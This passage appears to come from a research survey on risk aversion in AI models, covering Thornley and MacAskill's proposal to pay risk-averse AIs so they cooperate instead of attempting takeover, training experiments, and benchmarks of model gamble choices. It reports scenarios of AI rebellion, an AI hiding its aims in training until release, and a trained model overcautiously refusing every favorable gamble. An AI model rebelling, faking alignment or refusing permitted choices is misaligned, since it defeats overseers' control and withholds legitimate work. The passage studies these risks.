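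Two of Thornley and MacAskill's examples show the second-order attitude. Offered $40 for sure or a coin toss for $100, the AI with a = 0.01 takes the $40, because it values the toss at only $37.99. When both amounts are divided by ten, it values the toss at $4.88 and prefers it to a sure $4. The DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p² values the two tosses at $25 and $2.50, so it takes the sure amount both times.

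This is an advantage if the AI has to do ordinary work. Thornley and MacAskill also consider a = 0.000001, which makes an AI roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. The DT agent would need a 50% chance of $4,000 to give up the sure $1,000. Yet the AI with a = 0.000001 would trade a 50% chance of any prize, however large, for a 51% chance of about $3.94 million. Paying such an AI would be expensive, at roughly $1,000 a day, but Thornley and MacAskill expect the labor of a very capable AI to be worth more.

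The choice between gambles C and D shows the AI's first-order attitude to probability. The AI accepts C only if the chance of losing falls by a fixed share of the probability moved. That share is 46% for a gain or loss of $100 and 99.99% for $1,000.

However, neither first-order nor second-order risk aversion explains the price of $394, because both describe behavior as a risk becomes small. The rebellion involves chances near one half and an enormous prize.

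### The same utility function with large losses

A rare catastrophe is the reverse of that gamble. The probability is tiny, the outcome is a loss, and the CARA function has no floor to match its ceiling. Suppose an action loses ℓ with probability ε and otherwise brings an unlimited gain. Its expected utility is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε(1 − e^(aℓ)) = 1 − εe^(aℓ)

Doing nothing has a utility of zero, so the AI acts only if ε is below e^(−aℓ). The table shows this limit for a = 0.01, along with the two measures from the earlier sections.

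| Possible loss | Sure-avoidance multiple for tiny ε | Limit of μ/ε for splitting the loss | Highest acceptable chance for an unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.7 | 0.24 | 1 in 2.7 |
| $500 | 29 | 0.85 | 1 in 148 |
| $1,000 | 2,200 | 0.99 | 1 in 22,000 |
| $2,000 | 24 million | 0.9999 | 1 in 485 million |

For the DT agent, the first measure is 2 and the second is 0 at every size of loss. For any ε below 1, a large enough gain can compensate the agent. The CARA agent's caution grows exponentially with the loss, so a coefficient that gives sensible choices at $100 gives extreme ones at $2,000.

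An AI that cares only about its own money can't lose more than it has. If its entire wealth is the promised $394, the lowest acceptable odds are about 1 in 51. The extreme figures apply when the AI cares about something that can get much worse. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with the same utility function applied to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It would give up a nearly certain chance of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

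Taking over would let a risk-averse AI prevent catastrophes, but Thornley and MacAskill argue that softening them is almost as valuable to it. In their example, the disaster is 2,000 red paperclips, with a probability of 20%. Rebellion succeeds half the time and then prevents the disaster, so rebelling leaves a 10% chance of it. Cooperation prevents nothing, but it gives the AI a 51% chance of having $394 to spend on 394 blue paperclips. These offset only a fifth of the disaster, but under the AI's utility function they remove about 98% of the badness. Cooperating therefore leaves a 10.2% chance of a softened disaster, which is as bad as about a 0.2% chance of a full one, and a 9.8% chance of a full disaster. Together these are as bad as a 9.998% chance of a full disaster, which is slightly better than the 10% chance from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

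The same reasoning gives less assurance that the AI will follow instructions. An instruction may be well worth following even though it raises the risk of catastrophe. If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe, it will tolerate a tenfold increase in that risk. To tolerate a thousandfold increase, e.g. from one in a billion to one in a million, it has to be 99.9% sure. This is a serious problem for rare catastrophes, because a promise of payment is hardest to believe in a world where a catastrophe has happened. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the problem is only partly solved, and they advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints. They would pair it with goals such as following instructions, for which the worst outcomes are severe acts of disobedience.

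### Training on small prizes and testing on huge ones

Thornley and MacAskill suggest several ways to train models to be risk-averse. Some use established techniques, such as training a model to give risk-averse answers about hypothetical choices. A more ambitious method is to offer the model choices between lotteries with real payments and reward the choices a CARA agent would make. Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning instead adds payments to ordinary training. Each unit of reward comes with a payment large enough to raise the AI's utility by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1 and a is 0.01, the payment is $10.54 for the first unit of reward and $69.31 for the ninth. The policy with the highest expected reward then also has the highest expected utility, so training for ability also trains risk aversion.

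Developers can afford to train only with small prizes, and they can't safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built the RiskAverseOOD benchmark to test whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to high stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, and tested it on hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The "Cooperate" option is the one a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would choose.

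| Training method | How it works | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | As above, with some questions in which the best options tie | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers shift the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

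Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in a Gemma and a Llama model. A separate model trained to score answers ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperates 70% of the time would cooperate ten times in a row only 3% of the time.

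The range of 98 orders of magnitude is less demanding than it sounds because the CARA function is almost flat above $1,000. A prize of a million dollars and one of 10^70 dollars have nearly the same utility. With prizes this large, a model can often find the right answer by choosing the option more likely to pay out, without calculating anything.

Some items also include large losses. In one, the model has $70,000 and chooses between two gambles. The first has a 14% chance of losing it all and an 86% chance of winning $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing it all and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. The CARA agent takes the first, because for it a loss of that size outweighs any gain. The DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p² values the gambles at about $2,500 and $514,000 and takes the second, which the benchmark counts as a rebellion. An item like this tests caution about ruin, but its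 14% and 22% chances of loss are too high to show how a model treats a one-in-a-million risk.

### Writing the attitude into a model's character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described risk aversion to the model instead of showing it example choices. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", along with the CARA formula. The twelve versions differed in how many worked examples they included, whether they listed points on the utility curve, and whether they described an identity or a procedure.

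For each version, the teacher was a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The student, which had no constitution in its prompt, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions, none of which was a menu of gambles. Training moved the probabilities the student gave to the words in its answers toward the teacher's. The next table gives the average "Cooperate" rate on the medium, high and astronomical stakes of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The last column shows the best of three methods that do train on menus of gambles.

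| Model | No training | Best student | Its teacher | Best menu-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

Character training worked far better on the Gemma models. The comparison somewhat favors character training, because each student is the best of twelve. Statements of identity worked better than procedures on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

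Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer task or replacing numerical probabilities with words. The Qwen students had done poorly on the menus, but in these new formats they made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained models. On the Gemma models, menu training did as well or better.

Gemma-4-31B, the student with the highest score in the table, was badly overcautious. When it had to divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it put nothing into the gamble on any item. It also refused all 64 favorable gambles that a CARA agent should accept, although its teacher accepted every one. It answered the budget questions in about two tokens, without any calculation. Its high "Cooperate" rate is weak evidence that it learned the CARA function, since a simple habit of avoiding risk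 would produce much the same score.

Training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more often. On Qwen3.8-27B, the share of answers favoring them rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%. Part of this shift comes from the training method, because training on a control constitution about a small-town mineral museum raised the share to 53%. The shift could make deals more expensive. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for alignment research years later, when people can judge its quality. A five-year delay raises the price from $394 to about $633 at a discount rate of 10%, and to nearly $3,000 at 50%.

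The constitution's instructions on rare catastrophes conflict. One statement rules out ever giving up a plainly good bet to remove a tiny chance of loss, but the formula requires giving up any bet, however good, to remove a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. The experiments don't show which instruction a trained model would follow.

### Objections and replies

Gemma-4-31B's overcaution has a theoretical counterpart. Thornley and MacAskill note that an AI whose risk-aversion coefficient *a* is too high would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over working for a 51% chance of $394. With these numbers, the AI steals when *a* exceeds about 0.072. They reply that the safe range is wide, since values of *a* from 0.000001 to 0.01 all give affordable prices. This answers the worry about choosing the wrong coefficient, but it doesn't help with a model that refuses gambles without calculating,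 because that model has no coefficient to adjust.

Another objection is that anyone could buy such a cheap AI. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it cares more about how credible an offer is than how large it is. If it gives its developers a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider at most a 50% chance of paying, the outsider can't outbid them even by offering the whole universe. Developers can build a record of keeping promises, and a stranger's offer might be a test. But by the same arithmetic, if the AI gave an outsider a 52% chance of paying, an offer of $396 would beat any wage the developers could promise. The defense therefore depends on the developers' reputation with the AI.

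Wages also stop deterring rebellion once an AI is nearly certain that it can take over. An AI that is sure of a salary worth $800 will rebel if its chance of success is above 99.97%. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and hope earlier, weaker AIs will reveal their misalignment and help with safety research in return for payment.

The most serious objection is that the training may fail to generalize. An AI that already wants vast resources, and understands that it is in training, could make risk-averse choices until its developers release it. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is simple enough to teach before an AI can plan such a deception. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples. They add that the AI doesn't need to follow the formula exactly, as long as it prefers the wages on offer to the chances of takeover that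 actually arise. The results from small models make this plausible, but those models chose between imaginary prizes and could not seize anything.

### Whose attitude to risk?

An AI usually acts for someone else, and its attitude to its own wages doesn't determine how it should handle that person's money. Under the constitution, the model should be cautious only with its own resources and follow a user's preferences when handling the user's. Gemma-4-12B didn't make this distinction, and with a user's money at stake, its rate of CARA choices rose from 23% to 57%.

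Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two roles for an AI that acts on a person's behalf. They argue that a proxy should copy its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool should have an attitude that its developers set or restrict to get good results.

Their example of why a proxy needs this information is a choice of restaurant. Two people agree that a new restaurant is more than twice as good as an old one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. One takes the chance and the other books the old restaurant. An AI that knew only their tastes and the odds would choose the same restaurant for both. The argument for limits is that a reckless AI can expose its developers to legal, moral and reputational harm.

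Thornley and MacAskill think that payment can get a risk-averse AI to act risk-neutrally for its user, as a bonus does for a cautious trader who manages a fund. Suppose a user wants an AI with a = 0.01 to be risk-neutral about profits of up to $1,000. The user can pay it −100 ln(1 − y/2,000) dollars for a profit of y dollars, which is $28.77 for $500 and $69.31 for $1,000. The AI's utility is then y/2,000, so it is indifferent between a sure profit of $500 and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing.

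They say the same method works for any attitude the user might want, but it works only for attitudes that expected utility (EU) theory can express. A payment that depends on the result changes the AI's utility for that result but leaves its treatment of probabilities linear. Clatterbuck and colleagues emphasize that most people don't choose as EU predicts. To act as a proxy for someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, the AI would need payments that depend on both the gamble it chose and the result.

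## Measured choices of language models and a test of order

The proposals in the previous section would train models to follow a particular attitude to risk, but few developers do this. Ordinary models still choose between gambles when asked, and researchers have begun to measure those choices. Most of the measurements use coin tosses or other fairly likely outcomes, so they give some evidence about the order of a model's attitude to stakes but almost none about how it treats small probabilities.

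### Coin tosses from $10 to $10 million

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent, the amount at which it picks each option half the time.

In one experiment, the gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its mean, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The model chose between each gamble and 41 sure amounts, spaced 2.5% of the mean apart, with 50 trials per choice. The table gives the risk premium as a share of the mean.

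| Model | Mean of $10 | Mean of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

Opus 5's premium, as a percentage of the stakes, tripled while the stakes rose a millionfold, so the premium itself grew roughly as the stakes to the power 1.08. That looks like first-order risk aversion, in which the premium grows in proportion to the stakes and the percentage stays the same. If the premium had grown with the square of the stakes, the percentage would also have risen a millionfold.

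This experiment isn't enough to establish the order of the model's risk aversion, because the gamble's mean shrank along with its spread, whereas Segal and Spivak's definition shrinks a gamble around a fixed level of wealth. An EU agent that applies logarithmic utility to the payoff alone would pay a 13.4% premium at every scale in this experiment, and so would a DT agent with h(½) = 0.634. If the logarithmic agent also has $15 of other wealth, it pays 5% at a mean of $10 and 13.4% at $10 million, close to Opus 5 at both ends. The fit is worse in between, because this agent's premium would reach 13.2% by $1,000 and then level off, but Mikaelson and colleagues describe a progressive rise.

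The curves rule out constant absolute risk aversion for Opus 5, because an agent with such preferences and a 15% premium at $10 million would pay practically no premium at $10. They don't rule it out for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least judging by the two ends of its curve. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion and an 8% premium at $10 million would pay about 0.8% at $1 million, which is a third of one price step, and would look risk-neutral at every smaller stake.

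### Changing only the spread

Another of their experiments comes closer to a test of order. It used dollar gambles with no story attached and varied the spread separately from the mean. For a mean of $200, the narrowest gamble paid $170 or $230 and the widest paid $0 or $400, with standard deviations of $30 and $200. The next table shows the premium per dollar of standard deviation, calculated from the published results.

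| Model | Narrow gamble | Wide gamble |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With first-order risk aversion, this figure would be the same in both columns. With second-order aversion, the narrow gamble's figure would be about 15% of the wide gamble's, if the risks are small enough for the approximation to hold.

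The risk aversion of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 looks first-order. GLM-5.2 valued the narrow gamble at about $182 and the wide one at about $65. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion that gave the narrow gamble the same value would value the wide one at only $12. This is an inference from the published figures, since Mikaelson and colleagues did not set out to test order. The narrowest spread was still 15% of the mean, so a smooth utility function with a sharp bend could also fit. GLM-5.2 is not a simple DT agent either, because its premium per dollar of standard deviation fell to about 0.3 at a mean of $4, and a fixed h(½) can't produce that change.

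The 0.04 and 0.05 in the last row come from how the switch point was fitted, not from risk aversion. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted the sure amount when it equaled the mean and took the gamble at the next amount down, so the fitted switch point fell half a step below the mean. Without that half step, the figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are roughly a fifth to a quarter as large for the narrow gamble as for the wide one, not far from the second-order prediction. But the differences are only a step or two, and at a mean of $4 Opus 5 had a higher figure for the narrow gamble (0.13) than for the wide one (0.10).

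### Why newer models look neutral

Mikaelson and colleagues also compared how generations of OpenAI models chose between a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that varied in steps of one token. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie would score 9.5.

Newer models also gave steadier answers, except for Opus 5. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeats of the same question, compared with at most 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented all together or one at a time. The description of Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" in one sentence of the paper must be a slip, because more variation means less stability.

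Both trends probably occur because newer models calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models usually calculated it correctly too, but more often chose against it because of the scenario. In a review of the models' written reasoning, the share of GPT answers that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

Opus 5's answers still depend on the story, and some of what looks like risk aversion in them has another cause. In one scenario, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averages 45, and explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. An agent that doesn't want more of something can turn down a gamble for it whatever its attitude to risk.

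Kimi K3's valuation also depended on who received the payoff. It valued the coin toss at 9.60 tokens when the tokens were its own and at 7.76 when they belonged to a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.50 in both cases.

All these gambles had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend studying very small chances of extreme payoffs or failures.

### A 1% chance of $10 million

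Fish, Sosa and Murthy did use longer odds in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026). They tested 54 models and kept the 29 that gave competent and consistent answers. With prizes of $10, the models tended to treat the questions as arithmetic and maximize expected value. Clear differences between models appeared only with stakes of $1,000 or more.

Three of the five larger lotteries offered $1,000, with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%. The other two offered $10 million and $1 billion, each with a probability of 1%. Across the five, the models' valuations averaged 32% below expected value, ranging from 5% below for Grok 4.3 to 51% below for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

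These averages don't isolate the 1% lotteries. Claude Opus 4.6's 40% discount could mean that it discounted all five lotteries equally, or that it was neutral about the three ordinary ones and found the two long shots nearly worthless. Fish and colleagues do quote some models' choices between a 1% chance of $10 million and a sure $30,000. Grok 4.20 took the gamble, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the sure payment.

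Taking the money reveals little about how a model weights probabilities. An EU agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of $1 million values that gamble at about $24,000, so it takes the $30,000 too. The lists also couldn't measure strong overweighting, because the sure amounts stopped at 120% of the expected value, or $120,000. An agent with linear utility and the Tversky–Kahneman function from the earlier tables would value the 1% chance at about $400,000.

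The lotteries also poorly predicted the advice that models give. Fish and colleagues collected 508 real dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career, and had another model judge which replies were riskier. Models that described themselves in a standard questionnaire as more willing to take risks gave riskier advice. Their lottery scores did not help predict that advice, even in combination with the questionnaire. Claude models, for example, mostly described themselves as willing to take risks but chose cautiously in the lotteries. So even a precise measurement of order from stated odds may not predict a model's advice about a dangerous plan.

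Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested rarer and more extreme outcomes by giving 28 models the St. Petersburg lottery, in which each prize is twice as large and half as likely as the one before. They warn that a model can give a cautious-looking answer without sharing the mechanism that makes people cautious. Their rare outcomes, like those of Fish and colleagues, are gains.

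### Weighting functions fitted to models

Another approach is to fit prospect theory to a model's choices and read off the weighting function, but the results conflict. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, fitted cumulative prospect theory to several models and found most of them risk-neutral. Yet *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that models, like people, may show risk aversion, probability weighting or loss aversion. It also cites other work that found models more rational or less consistent than people.

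Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested whether prospect theory fits language models' choices. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and estimated an exponent γ for the Tversky–Kahneman weighting function and an exponent for utility. A γ below 1 overweights small probabilities and a γ above 1 underweights them. For two models, the fitted theory predicted choices too poorly to meet the study's criteria. For the other five, γ ranged from 0.577 to 3.645, compared with 0.685 for people.

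Since γ is also this function's exponent at zero, a fitted γ implies an attitude to splitting a rare loss. The last two columns of the next table give the implied limit of μ/ε, first with linear utility and then with the fitted utility exponent β, for which the limit is 1 − 2^(1−β/γ).

| Model | γ | Utility exponent | Limit, weighting only | Limit, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
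| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 0.495 | 0.15 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | 0.598 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.888 | 0.447 | −0.57 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.645 | 0.429 | −0.65 | −0.84 |

When the fitted utility is included, all five models prefer the single large loss, because prospect theory makes utility convex for losses. Judged by γ alone, three of them would appear to have a first-order aversion to a rare, concentrated loss.

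Neither column is a reliable prediction. γ and the utility exponent are estimated from choices about gains, and the predictions rest on the assumption that both also apply to losses. The curve's shape near zero again comes from the formula. The rule that links utilities to choices has no separate parameter for random error, so noisy answers can distort the parameter estimates.

The instructions also affect the estimates. Wang and colleagues forbade GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to calculate expected values and switched off reasoning in the open models. They then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", matching each phrase to the probability that the model assigned to it. The estimates of γ and of loss aversion changed substantially, and γ rose for most models.

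Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found an even stronger effect of wording. Five models chose between options with equal expected values, described either as chances to gain or as chances to prevent a loss. When asked to act as the coach of a team in a championship game, they chose the riskiest play 86% of the time if the team was behind and 1% of the time if the score was level. The effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers and disappeared when Payne presented the same choices as pure mathematics. A weighting function estimated from one kind of wording may therefore reflect the wording as much as the model.

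### Consistency without stated odds

The evidence for a stable risk attitude is better when models judge the danger themselves. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people steer a drone through wind, assign hospital patients to levels of urgency and invest a portfolio. In each task, the models and people rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how cautiously to act. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

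However, the ranking of the models changed between tasks when Sun and colleagues measured how quickly caution increased as the reported danger rose. That rate is closer to what an order of attitude describes. But a danger rating of 20 out of 100 is not a probability of 20%, so the results can't show whether a premium shrinks in proportion to the probability of a loss or to the square of that probability.

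### A test with rare losses

None of these studies measures how the amount a model would pay to avoid a large loss changes as the loss becomes rarer. A direct test could have the model choose between some chance of a large loss and twice that chance of a loss half as large.

1. Fix a loss ℓ, such as $1 million, and state who bears it and that they face no other risks.
2. Set ε to 0.3. One option is then a 60% chance of losing $500,000, and the other is some smaller chance of losing the full $1 million.
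3. Vary the chance of the full loss until the model picks each option half the time. The probability premium μ is 0.3 minus that chance.
4. Repeat with ε at 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and so on down to 0.00001.
5. Plot log μ against log ε.

A line with slope 1 indicates a first-order attitude, and slope 2 a second-order one. The next table shows what the test should find for four known agents, with μ given as a percentage of ε. This percentage stays constant under a first-order attitude and falls in proportion to ε under a second-order one.

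| ε | EU, aℓ = 1 | DT, square root | DT, 2p − p² | RDU, aℓ = 0.1 and 2p − p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24.5% | 50% | 20.5% | 22.8% |
| 0.1 | 24.5% | 50% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.01 | 24.5% | 50% | 0.51% | 3.0% |
| 0.001 | 24.5% | 50% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 0.00001 | 24.5% | 50% | 0.0005% | 2.5% |

The last column shows why the test needs many steps. Between 0.3 and 0.1 this agent's line has a slope of 1.95, so it looks second-order. The slope falls to 1.43 over the next factor of ten and to 1.07 over the one after that, as the utility term becomes dominant. A single line through all the points would hide this change, so researchers should also report the slope between each pair of neighboring points. If a model prefers the concentrated loss, μ is negative and has no logarithm, so the plot needs −μ.

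### Separating utility from weighting

A slope of 1 could come from either utility or weighting. Changing the size of the loss usually distinguishes the two. With the square root function and linear utility, μ is 50% of ε whether the loss is $100,000 or $10 million. With constant absolute risk aversion and a = 0.000001, μ rises from 2.5% of ε at $100,000 to 24.5% at $1 million and 98.7% at $10 million.

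This method fails when the disutility of a loss is a power of its size. For example, an EU agent might assign a loss of ℓ a disutility of ℓ², while a DT agent might weight probabilities by their square root. The EU agent then evaluates a loss of ℓ with probability ε as εℓ², and the DT agent evaluates it as √ε × ℓ, which is the square root of εℓ². The two agents therefore make identical choices whenever each option has only one possible loss, including when they pay to remove a risk.

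A second series with fixed odds separates the EU agent from the DT agent. It starts with an even chance of losing ℓ or nothing and moves probability ε from each of these outcomes to a loss of ℓ/2, as in gambles C and D. We then measure the amount μ by which the chance of losing ℓ in the original gamble must fall below ½ to make it equally good. Because p₀ is fixed at ½, smooth weighting contributes only a second-order term, by Theorem 5.1. As ε shrinks, μ/ε therefore tends to ½ for the EU agent and to zero for the DT agent. In general, the limit in this series depends only on utility, so comparing it with the limit in the first series gives the exponent of h at zero.

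The test should also include sure payments, to estimate the sure-avoidance multiple h(ε)/ε. Suppose a model faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $10. The next table gives the most that different agents would pay to remove this risk.

| Agent | Highest sure payment |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $10 |
| EU, aℓ = 1 | $17 |
| DT, 2p − p² | $20 |
| EU, aℓ = 5 | $295 |
| DT, Tversky–Kahneman | $355 |
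| DT, square root | $3,160 |
| DT, Prelec from the worst outcome | $7,480 |

The range is so wide that the payments on offer should rise by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. The size of the loss has to vary here as well, because the prices of $295 and $355 are so similar. If the loss is only $100,000, the EU agent will pay $1.30 to remove an expected loss of $1, but the DT agent will still pay about 35 times the expected loss. For small losses, the price as a multiple of the expected loss approaches h(ε)/ε, as long as utility is smooth at current wealth.

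### Second-order or neutral?

The first series can't distinguish a second-order agent from a neutral one when ε is tiny. At ε = 0.00001, the DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p² requires the chance of the full loss to fall by 0.0005% of its value, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100,000.5. If the chances on offer are spaced at 2.5% of ε, the premium is smaller than one step when ε is below about 5%.

Finer steps help only if the model answers consistently. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the coin toss had a standard deviation of about 3% of the mean. If its switch point in this test varied by the same share of ε, measuring the premium to within half its size (one standard error) would take about 15,600 repetitions at ε = 0.001, where the premium is 0.05%, and about 1.6 million at ε = 0.0001. Evidence for slope 2 therefore has to come mainly from the larger probabilities.

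The sure payments distinguish the two agents much better, because the DT agent's multiple stays near 2 however small ε is. If a model shows no premium for splitting, a steady multiple of 2 means that it weights probabilities smoothly, and a multiple of 1 means that it is neutral for practical purposes at those probabilities.

### Other rules that could look like an order

A model that simply calculates expected values has a μ of zero at every probability, so the logarithmic plot should be empty. In practice, the plot may show a perfect line with slope 1. If the model always breaks ties in favor of the half-sized loss, its switch point falls half a step below ε. With steps of 2.5% of ε, that creates an apparent premium of 1.25% of ε at every probability. Leaving out exact ties avoids this error, and repeating the test with different steps reveals it, because the apparent premium changes with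 the step size and a real one does not.

Researchers could also ask for a direct answer in some trials and allow reasoning in others. Among the OpenAI models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, early generations were closer to risk-neutral when they reasoned before answering. If the premium disappears when a model reasons, that would suggest that its attitude to risk depends on whether it does the calculation.

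Refusals should be counted separately from choices. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because a safety filter blocked so many of its answers. The model refused every question about its own tokens and up to a third of the questions in some bare dollar gambles. In the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Counting refusals as cautious choices would inflate μ, and dropping them would bias μ if the model refuses more often near some probabilities than others. Each estimate should therefore appear with the refusal rates for both orders of the options.

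Some models also seem to treat certain outcomes as unacceptable at any probability. Mikaelson and colleagues found this pattern in scenarios where a low result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording hardly changed those answers. In the proposed test, a model with such a rule would reject any chance of the full loss, so μ would equal ε at every step and the slope would be exactly 1. A very risk-averse EU agent looks similar at one loss size, but its μ/ε rises gradually toward 1 as the loss grows, while the ratio for a model with the rule jumps to 1 at the threshold.

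A limit on probability produces a different pattern. If a model calculates expected values but never accepts more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of the full loss, μ is ε minus 0.001 for any ε above that limit. The slope is close to 1 at large probabilities and steepens as ε falls toward 0.001. Below the limit, μ is zero.

| Rule | μ/ε for splitting | Sure payment as a multiple of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
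| Calculates expected value | 0, apart from ties | 1 |
| Smooth weighting, linear utility | falls in proportion to ε | steady, above 1 |
| Smooth, concave utility | constant, usually higher for larger losses | steady, higher for larger losses |
| Weighting with an exponent below 1 | constant, the same for every loss | rises as ε falls |
| Never accepts the full loss | 1 | rises in proportion to 1/ε |

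Researchers could first check the test on a model whose risk attitude they already know. They could instruct a model to follow a given formula, or use one trained on the CARA function with a = 0.01, for which μ should be 24% of ε at a loss of $100 and 99% at $1,000. If the test can't recover those figures, the slopes it gives for other models are weak evidence of their risk attitudes.
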